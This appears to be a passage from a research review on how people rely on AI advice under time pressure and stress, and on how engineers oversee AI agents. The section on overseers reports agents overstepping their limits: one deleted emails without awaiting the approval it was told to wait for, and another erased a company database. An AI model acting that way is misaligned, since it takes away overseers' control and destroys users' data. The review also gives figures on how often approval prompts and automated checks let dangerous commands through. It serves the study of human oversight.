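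Swaroop and colleagues studied the timing of advice in more detail. They recruited US adults online to play doctors treating sick aliens. Participants had to work out the best medicine for each alien from its symptoms and a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation from the start, while others saw it only after giving a first answer.

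The second and clearer of two experiments had 316 participants. Some worked without a timer, while others had a clock that recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The researchers measured overreliance as how often people gave the same answer as the AI when it had not recommended the best medicine.

| | Overreliance without timer | Overreliance with timer | Seconds per puzzle without timer | Seconds per puzzle with timer |
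|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

The increase from 41% to 59% is the largest effect in these experiments suggesting that haste leads people to accept poor advice, but it may overstate the AI's influence. Participants who saw the advice first never gave an answer of their own, so we can't tell how often they would have chosen the same medicine anyway. Hurried people might well settle for the second-best medicine even without advice.

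People scored higher with the AI despite relying on it too much. Without it, the timer reduced their score from 0.66 to 0.51, where 1 means choosing the best medicine every time. With the advice shown first, the score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Making people answer before seeing the advice reduced overreliance under the timer, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle and did not make them reliably more accurate.

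In the earlier experiment, the same 159 people worked with and without a timer in alternating five-minute blocks. Overreliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% without the timer to 56% with it, which could be chance. After working with the timer, people kept up the same fast pace when it was removed. If overseers do the same, they could keep using shortcuts learned on busy nights even when there is less work.

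### Why the results differ

The experiments used different tasks, so any explanation for their different results is tentative. The table lists the conditions that seem most likely to matter.

| Experiment | Shorter and longer times | How good the advice was | Could people check it? | Reliance under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds, or no limit | Very accurate on about half the images | Yes, but only by estimating again | Slightly higher |
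| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 seconds of viewing | 92% correct | No, the faces had gone | Higher, mostly from more disagreements |
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 seconds | 85% correct | Yes, by searching the bag | No detectable change |
| Swaroop and colleagues (advice first) | 60 seconds recommended, or no limit | Best answer 60% of the time | Yes, but finding a better answer took time | Higher |

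Rieger and colleagues think that the pressure in their experiment may have been too mild. Earlier studies that found greater reliance used much tighter limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. How tight a limit is depends on how long the task usually takes. People usually take five or six seconds to compare two faces, so a limit of two seconds is severe and ten is generous. The timer on the alien puzzles cut the time people took almost in half, although nothing happened if they ran over.

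How good the aid is compared with the person also matters. The luggage screeners were about as accurate as their aid, so they had little to gain by deferring to it. In the face experiment, the system was much better than the participants. Hua and colleagues had first tried an easier set of faces, on which people did well without help. The effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

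*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009) describes an experiment that varied time pressure and the reliability of an automated aid in a simulated drone search for targets. People with less time depended more on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Evidently, they did not adjust their dependence to the quality of the advice enough to protect their results from a poor aid.

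Hurried people may have overrelied on the AI in the alien puzzles because they could quickly confirm that the recommended medicine would work, but had to go through the rules themselves to find out whether another would work better. An engineer could face the same problem. A tool that reports an intruder might point to a login at an unusual hour, which takes ten seconds to confirm. Ruling out a scheduled job or a fault in the agent takes much longer, so a hurried engineer may check only the login.

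None of these experiments measured rigidity directly, because none gave people new evidence against the advice after they had accepted it.

### Higher stakes and acute stress

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) created pressure with money rather than a time limit. They asked US crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Forty participants received a fixed payment. Another 45 could lose part of a bonus with each mistake. In the high-stakes half of the task, each mistake cost $0.80 of a possible $2, so three mistakes eliminated the bonus. In the low-stakes half, each mistake cost $0.10 of a possible $1.

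When the stakes were high, people were more likely than the fixed-payment group to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, and no worse at resisting it when it was wrong. When the stakes were low, they became worse at resisting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith conclude that performance pressure improves decisions made with AI, but the two groups' overall accuracy was 48% and 49%, no better than chance when there are two possible answers. The researchers deliberately chose reviews that the AI got wrong half the time, so following it more often could hardly improve accuracy. The measured effects were also very small, and the analysis included only 85 of the 161 people recruited.

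Losing 80 cents is far less serious than an emergency, and the researchers did not measure whether participants felt stressed. They described the effect of stress on decisions made with AI as understudied, and experiments that deliberately induce acute stress are still rare.

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, ran an experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Of the 80 participants, 75 were on active duty and 63 were men. About half took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure with a speech and mental arithmetic like those in the Melbourne experiment. The rest did a harmless version. Cortisol levels and scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose only in the first group, so the procedure caused stress as intended.

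Participants then tried to predict the next number in a sequence of 1s, 2s and 3s. On each of 100 trials, they chose a number, saw an AI partner's choice and made a final decision. They worked with two partners in turn. The researchers had told them that both were right about 90% of the time, but one was right only 60% of the time. Only half the participants knew they were earning $0.40 for every correct answer.

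McGuire and Bernkopf expected stressed people to rely more on the AI, because stress should push them towards quick, intuitive decisions. Overall, stress had no significant effect on how often people adopted the AI's answer when it differed from their own, though stressed people reported more trust in both partners. A researcher who had measured only reported trust in the AI would have concluded that stress increased reliance.

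Among the men, those who did not know about the money relied less on the better partner when stressed than when calm, while those who knew about it showed no such difference. Stressed men relied on the better partner more than the worse one by 27 percentage points with the incentive and by 10 without it. Stress may therefore make people slower to learn which adviser to trust, unless they have a reason to pay attention. But the researchers examined many combinations of stress, money, partner and sex, and some will look significant by chance. They also had fewer participants than they wanted because of the pandemic.

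This experiment comes closer to testing rigidity than the time-pressure experiments do, because participants had to abandon a false belief about the weaker partner. They generally did, in both the stressed and the calm groups. However, they had done 20 practice trials with each partner before the stress began, so some may have changed their minds while still calm. The speech and arithmetic were also over before the main task started, whereas the engineer's stress comes from the problem itself.

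### Who resists the pull?

In the pathology experiment, people with more experience relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands, from less than five years of experience to more than 15. Reliance fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 with each step up, so the model predicts a difference of 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so that end of the comparison is uncertain.

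The experts' reliance on the AI was 0.03 lower for each step up a five-point scale of confidence in their unaided estimate, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and 0.08 higher for each step up in confidence in their aided estimate. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI align more closely with it. But people may equally feel surer once their answer is close to the machine's, as Holbrook's participants did when a robot agreed with them at random.

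Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the most experienced pathologists may have rejected good advice along with bad, since the AI improved accuracy on average. Their analysis of experience combined good and bad advice, so it can't show whether these pathologists were better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

Self-confidence protected people from wrong advice in the face experiment too. When the system was wrong, people switched to its answer on 33% of the pairs where they had only guessed, but on 7% of those where they had felt certain. Their confidence was a useful but limited guide to accuracy, since first answers were correct 74% of the time when people felt certain and 57% when they were guessing. People who felt certain were still wrong about a quarter of the time, and on those pairs their confidence made them harder to correct.

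In both of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would overrely. On hard puzzles under the timer, these people scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The researchers found this while exploring their data, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that delaying the advice could help some people much more than others.

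Military training may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. The survey experiment did not induce stress, and the time limit varied together with the difficulty of the image, so it can't show how pressure affects either group.

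In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and about 18% for the public when they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

The cadets' training could plausibly explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. In untimed practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer. But after the analysis accounted for group, neither practice scores nor knowledge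 of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets, or how seriously they took the survey, may therefore explain the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44% of the time and the public 45%. They take this as a sign that training reduces excessive trust without reducing excessive distrust. But the analysis has about as many rounds as it would if it included those where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If it did, many of these "rejections" came from people who were already right and had nothing to change.

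When the researchers described the AI or analyst as extensively tested, cadets switched nearly twice as often as when it was described as still in testing. Among the public, the description made almost no difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser would be a good habit in real life, but it could not help the cadets in this experiment because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, regardless of the description.

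## Is it better for the machine to describe the situation or to recommend an action?

A description is usually safer when the machine may be wrong and the overseer knows the job well. A recommendation works better when the overseer is a novice, the decision must be made in seconds, or the system is very reliable. However, a description can also steer people towards a particular action, and a recommendation does less harm to someone who has already thought about the problem.

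The experiments behind these conclusions varied the kind of help people received, and some also varied its accuracy, but none compared stressed people with calm ones.

### Pilots flying into ice

Ice changes how an aircraft flies, but pilots find the changes hard to sense. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that the sensors of the time mainly detected the ice itself and not its effect on the aircraft. After an airliner crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, the flight recorder's 96 measurements helped investigators find the cause, but the crew had seen no such information in flight. Bragg and colleagues were developing a "smart icing system" to estimate the ice's effect and inform the crew.

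Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two decision aids for pilots dealing with icing. Nine pilots had a status display, which described the icing, nine had a command display, which told them what to do, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with the type of icing, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

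Sarter and Schroeder tested two kinds of display with pilots facing in-flight icing: status displays, which describe the situation, and command displays, which recommend an action. Both helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, especially if they used command displays or faced unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

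One explanation is that a recommended action removes the step at which a person would notice a mismatch between the machine's account and what is happening. If the engineer's display reads "intruder", the engineer still has to decide how to respond. While choosing between pausing the agent and cutting off its access, they may look at what it is deleting and see that the deletions match the approved clean-up job. If the display reads "revoke the agent's access now", they can obey without thinking about intruders. An unfamiliar problem makes this worse, because the person has no expectations to compare with the machine's account.

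The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because a wrong command may also do more harm by being more specific. An engineer who wrongly believes there is an intruder might do something harmless, such as pausing the agent, while one who wrongly obeys "restore last night's backup" loses a day's records. With only nine pilots in each group, differences between the pilots could also explain part of the gap between the displays.

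The finding matches a pattern that human-factors researchers call the lumberjack effect. As automation takes over more of a task, people do better while it works and worse when it fails. Some researchers dispute whether this holds in complex workplaces such as control rooms. Evidence on aids that recommend an action is also fairly scarce. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) notes that most research on what makes people depend on decision aids has used aids that diagnose a problem.

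### "Look here" and "do this"

In chess, a correct recommendation can still cause trouble later. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to professionals. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it marked the same moments as important without suggesting a move (an attention signal). Players also played some games without help.

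Action signals improved the immediate move most, but over the next few moves players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals made players slow down and think, which improved the immediate move less but led to stronger play afterwards. Players did better with either signal than with no help.

Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of being told which move to make just from being told where to look. Less experienced players gained less from being told where to look, presumably because they couldn't always find the right move once they looked.

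Poulidis and colleagues think that action signals interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. Another possibility is that the best move led to positions the players didn't know how to handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that an optimal move assumes optimal moves afterwards, which a person may fail to find. They start from a principle of reinforcement learning, in which

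value of an action = immediate reward + value of the situation it leads to

The value of an action depends on who has to deal with the situation it leads to. Suppose one move in a game leads to a position that a perfect player would win 90% of the time, but the human player only 50%. Another leads to a position that a perfect player would win 80% of the time and the human 65%. A tool that assumes perfect play will recommend the first move, although the human would do better with the second.

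The engineer could face the same difficulty. A tool might correctly advise revoking the agent's access, which stops the deletions but leaves a job half finished and some tables locked. An engineer who hasn't worked out what the agent was doing may not know what to do next.

The chess experiment used highly accurate signals, so it can't show what happens when signals are wrong. An attention signal also contains less information than a status display, so it is more like the 2:10 a.m. alert than an assessment that names an intruder. Every signal in the experiment marked a moment that mattered, whereas many of the engineer's alerts are false alarms.

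### Airline pilots choosing where to land

When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport, often with little time and a lot of information to gather. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), three experienced pilots compared two mock-ups of a tool for making this choice. One marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as bad weather, while the other ranked the airports and recommended one.

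The pilots tended to prefer the hints. They did not want to work out how far to trust the tool during an emergency. One said that if he had to doubt its information, checking it would take more of his attention than making the decision himself. Another had diverted only four or five times in twelve years, and wanted a tool he could get used to on ordinary flights.

Three pilots' opinions can't show which kind of help works better, so Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested working versions on 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator, with eight pilots using each version. In the most revealing scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it did not account for traffic, and many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there. The researchers had told pilots that the tool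 used only the information in the table of airports.

| Version of the tool | During normal flight | After the emergency began | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Table of airports | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Table with up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems highlighted | Same table, with highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
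| Continuous support and recommendations | Table with possible problems highlighted | Table with up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 |

Pilots who had only recommendations overlooked the traffic significantly more often than pilots without AI. They had plenty of time in this scenario, so haste doesn't explain the error. The two of the eight who did think of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and come up with their own options. This supports the idea that a recommendation does harm by replacing a person's own reasoning.

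The experiment is weaker evidence that recommendations are worse than continuous support. If the two were equally risky, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as six against four, in the same direction, about 30% of the time.

Continuous support also influenced pilots' choices. It highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a better choice than Hanover. Pilots who didn't see the highlights dismissed the wet runways or didn't mention them. Some who did see them judged the runways safe but still found the red hard to ignore. An engineer might similarly read a red "intruder" label as an instruction to shut the agent down.

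Recommendations did not save time compared with continuous support. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner, on average, than pilots without AI. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both recommendations and continuous support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Many pilots with both had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone had to check the suggestion from scratch.

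Such preparation helps only if the emergency resembles the one people prepared for. Before the Hamburg closure, pilots had mostly looked for somewhere to land quickly, but after it they needed an airport close to their destination.

Some pilots used the tool in a way that could make them more rigid. They relaxed the criteria behind its recommendations until it recommended the airport they already preferred, then took that as confirmation. One pilot could not get the tool to recommend his preferred airport, which made him reconsider. Similarly, an engineer who raised the threshold for "unusual activity" until the intruder warning disappeared would have learned nothing about the agent.

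### Taking options away

A machine can go beyond recommending an action and stop people from choosing others. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 online participants to oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten videos, the drone met a problem such as bad weather or a broken camera, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. One group could choose from six actions. For the other groups, an AI had greyed out unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one.

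In the first nine videos, the AI always left the correct action available. People with one action left decided faster and more accurately than people with two, four or six, who didn't differ significantly from each other in speed or accuracy. If people had been guessing, cutting six actions to two would have made them far more accurate. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, so it probably removed mostly actions that people wouldn't have chosen anyway and left them with the hard part of the decision.

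In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants with one action left felt less morally responsible than the other groups. They also felt they had less influence on the outcome and knew less about the situation. Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

In this experiment, performance improved only when people no longer had a real choice, which is a problem for anyone who wants both better performance and a responsible overseer. People could still reject the last remaining action, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions in that group. Rejections made up less than 2% of decisions overall.

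The experiment did not test an AI that greyed out the correct action and left a wrong one available, which is the greater danger for an overseer. If the engineer's tool wrongly diagnosed an intruder, it might block "let the job finish" as unsafe. The engineer could then find the manager's approval, change their mind and still be unable to let the job finish. Faas and colleagues also used people with little or no oversight experience, who might accept restrictions more readily than experts would.

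### Advice before or after one's own judgment

A recommendation can come before or after people have thought about the problem themselves. In the alien-medicine puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, asking people to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance under a timer but took longer. One of the airline pilots compared this to the good practice of a captain asking for the first officer's view before giving his own. Otherwise the first officer may simply agree, leaving the crew without a second opinion.

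However, once people have given an answer, they may be reluctant to change it. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When expert advice fails to reduce the productivity gap*, asked tournament chess players to evaluate positions, showed them the answers of a stronger or weaker human player, and let them revise. Good advice did not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger players, partly because weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation. The experiment had no group that saw the advice before answering, so it can't show whether answering first made players stubborn.

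Another approach is to make people wait. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), university-educated members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

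Trust strongly affected how doctors used the AI's advice. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI disagreed and was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In the science task, the researchers made people whose trust was above 8 wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their final one. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. For people whose trust was below 5, they showed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before revealing the answer, which did not help. The first delay may have worked because people had the AI's answer to think about while they waited, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the two delays were meant to correct opposite problems in different groups.

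Giving people reasons to doubt the AI's answer also helped when their trust was high, reducing overreliance by 10–23%. These reasons resemble the evidence on the Navy's display that something was not a threat. They helped less when the researchers showed them every time. When the AI was overconfident, showing them every time left highly trusting people worse off than never showing them. An engineer who sees three reasons for doubt on every alert may stop reading them.

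A company could not easily copy this method, because it relied on people rating their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from behaviour, but the results were not accurate enough. A simpler rule would be to require a pause only before actions that are hard to undo. A ten-second pause would take up about 3% of the engineer's five minutes, but it would be too long for someone who has seven seconds to save a drone.

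Zhang's doctoral thesis concludes that recommendations can help but should come late in the decision process. In the engineer's case, the tool could first show what the agent had deleted and who had approved it, then prompt the engineer for the most likely cause, and only then suggest a response.

### Several AI advisers

An overseer could also ask several AIs for advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 crowd workers in Japan. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time. The researchers did not vary stress or time pressure.

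In two of the three tasks, accuracy improved more with three AIs than with one. In the income task, for example, average accuracy rose from about 71% with one AI to 74% with three. Using five AIs did not improve accuracy further.

The AIs' agreement had a much larger effect on people's behaviour. The table shows how often people with three AIs switched to the majority's answer when it differed from their own. (The figures for wrong majorities follow from how often people kept a correct answer.)

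| Task | Majority right, all three agree | Majority right, one dissents | Majority wrong, all three agree | Majority wrong, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

A single dissenting AI made people much less likely to adopt an answer, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, it mainly raised the threshold for accepting advice and did not clearly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. A dissenter would therefore help an overseer who trusts the machine too much but hinder one who trusts it too little.

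Whether people should defer to a unanimous panel of AIs depends on how independent its members are. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right in 34.3% of cases and all three wrong in 2.7%. A unanimous answer is then right about 93% of the time (34.3/37). The figure is lower if the AIs share a source of error, such as a faulty log.

The same arithmetic helps explain why five AIs were no better than three. When five independent advisers of this quality split three to two, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba found that such splits did not improve people's accuracy, which they attribute to confusion. They may be partly right, since people did improve when three AIs split two to one, which should be equally informative. Reading five explanations also takes time that an overseer may not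 have.

### When a command is better

Sarter and Schroeder's standard of perfect reliability is stricter than necessary. Suppose the tool is right with probability p. Let G be the extra benefit of a correct command over a correct description, and L the extra harm of a wrong command over a wrong description. On average, the command is better when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

A correct command might make the engineer act a minute sooner than a description would, saving 1,000 more records. If a wrong command does extra harm equal to losing 9,000 records, commands are better only if the tool is right more than 90% of the time. If the extra harm equals losing only 1,000 records, the tool needs to be right just over half the time.

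G is large for novices because they may not know what to do with a description. This is why the less experienced chess players needed more explicit help. An engineer in their first week might understand "intruder" but not know how to revoke the agent's access without breaking other services.

When people have only seconds to act, G is large, and L may be small because they would have no time to check a description either. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision when they have no time to compare alternatives. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who improvises could steer back into danger. Such a system can reasonably give commands because it handles a narrow, well-understood problem very reliably. Interpreting an AI agent's behaviour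 is a much less predictable task.

L also depends on what the command tells people to do. It is small for pausing the agent but large for restoring a backup. The engineer's tool could therefore recommend the pause at once, then describe the evidence and let the engineer choose any step that is harder to reverse.

Acute stress could strengthen the case for either descriptions or commands. Stress impairs working memory, so stressed people may find it harder to turn a description into a plan, which would make commands more useful. But if stress also makes them less likely to question a command, a wrong one would do more harm.

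## Are people who monitor AI systems in the same position as the people studied?

People who oversee AI agents are only partly in the same position as the people studied. Like naval officers and pilots, they may have to act within minutes on unclear information. But they spend most of their time on routine work, real emergencies are rare, and an agent can finish doing damage before anyone has read the alert. Most of these differences should make rigidity more likely. This is largely an inference, because researchers have so far observed or questioned such overseers only in calm conditions.

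### What overseers do

An overseer can approve an agent's actions before it takes them, review alerts, halt a run, or roll back the software to its previous version. The most detailed figures on approvals and interruptions come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and so has an interest in the results.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 73% of the actions agents took through the company's public interface had some human involvement, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the actions from limited information. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%). Other developers supervise their agents more closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for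 at most ten steps before a person intervened.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to move from checking every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop, typically about 45 seconds.) In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

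People asked to approve each step rarely refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, although they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

A careful reader might also approve 97% of requests, since most are harmless. To find out how carefully people read, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swap one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that the check let through, so using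 both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

The company reports no stress or time limit in this experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so an engineer guarding a real customer database would probably do better. The company also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, we can't tell whether long sessions made them worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve commands.

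In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The software resumes asking a person about each action only after the check has blocked the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session. The developer Simon Willison agreed that this is better than constant confirmation, but pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. The change also gives people fewer but harder decisions about work they haven't been following. People who only monitor automation notice failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves, a problem that *From 911 to Hospital* raises for ambulance crews.

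Few people seem to watch agents as they work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but most never looked at its reasoning during a run. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer stopped the agent, rewrote the instructions and started again, because redirecting it hadn't worked. A restart clears the agent's muddled context, but if the developer is wrong about what happened, the new instructions will contain the same mistake.

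Many of these developers also treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it then did. Users of Claude Code question plans far more often than individual actions. If both habits are common, people question the agent mostly at the start, then judge the finished work by a plan that the agent may have abandoned.

### Stopping an agent in time

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them without waiting. She wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. She understood the problem at once, so rigidity played no part. She lacked control, the other half of what Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs.

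Other agents have left even less time than the five minutes the engineer has at 2:10 a.m. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that a coding agent erased a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar allegation by a developer.

An overseer has no time to be flexible or rigid about a decision that is over in nine seconds. Their judgment matters beforehand, when they decide what the agent may access, and afterwards, when they work out what happened and what to restore. Threat-rigidity theory would apply afterwards, because the loss is known, people are alarmed and the cause is still unclear. For example, an engineer might follow the practised routine and restore last night's backup while the agent still has the access it used to delete the records.

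When an action takes more than a few seconds but less than a few minutes, having to act fast should make people fall back on whatever they have rehearsed. The time-pressure experiments give this some indirect support. Falling back on a rehearsed response is fine if that response is a pause that has little downside.

### Overseers in workshops and in the laboratory

Two recent studies observed people doing oversight work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers. The researchers describe the task as having no direct time pressure, although 20 minutes allows only about 15 seconds per answer.

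Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later agreed that this was inefficient and that they could not have finished that way. One said that the layout of the answers had made her group's task look like ordinary grading, so she "reverted to old habits". Threat-rigidity theory predicts that people fall back on familiar responses under threat, but these participants did so without any threat. After discussing it, participants proposed better methods, such as looking first at answers with zero or full marks, or at students who had narrowly failed. When designing a better screen, two groups left out the accept and reject buttons to discourage people from regrading everything. People can evidently revise a poor method of oversight when they have time to discuss it, but an engineer working alone at night does not have that opportunity.

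*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users, eight of them students. Participants said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had done it. One described becoming "more mindless" when rushing, and another said that when really busy they might not even notice. These are participants' recollections, and the researchers did not vary time pressure in their later experiment.

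In that experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. The table shows how far people got on the 71 usable tasks with a hidden defect.

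| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

People failed to seek alternatives far more often than they failed to revise a judgment. In about half the tasks, they never produced evidence that would have contradicted the agent, often because they reran an example the agent had already passed. When they had such evidence, they missed its meaning in only five of 35 cases, and in some of those five they may simply not have understood the output. This suggests that calm overseers usually act on contrary evidence once they find it, and that a tool could help most by leading them to it.

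Participants usually didn't realize when they had failed. Of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place and rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five on 34. Time spent was a better indicator of success. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. An overseer with only five minutes could not have spent as long as participants typically did when they succeeded.

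### How the setting differs

The Navy's scenarios and the checklist trials were full of real emergencies, whereas an overseer of AI agents sees mostly harmless requests. This should make rigid inaction more likely, and some experimental evidence supports this. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already seen. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and both experiments took place in calm conditions. If these results hold, a few quiet hours could undo most of the alertness that an incident creates.

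People need prompt, clear feedback to develop sound intuitions, but someone who monitors an AI system may not learn for weeks that they approved a bad change. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did, so using agents had apparently taught them little about catching agents' mistakes. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, though their confidence hardly changed. Every participant got this feedback, so practice alone may explain part of the rise.

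Ambulance crews learn from frequent feedback not to rely on what dispatch tells them. Of the 25 US clinicians interviewed for *From 911 to Hospital*, 19 had learned to expect distorted information from dispatch. One service's dispatchers used the label "injury major" for both a hurt toe and an amputation, and a clinician sent to treat abdominal pain had sometimes found a cardiac arrest. Crews discover such errors within minutes of arriving, so they assess every patient afresh. An overseer whose summaries are nearly always right has little reason to form that habit and so, by inference, may fixate more easily on a wrong summary.

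Ambulance clinicians said that in a crisis they fall back on their training and protocols and can get tunnel vision. A simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, which varied paramedics' stress but involved no AI, fits this account. Stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse.

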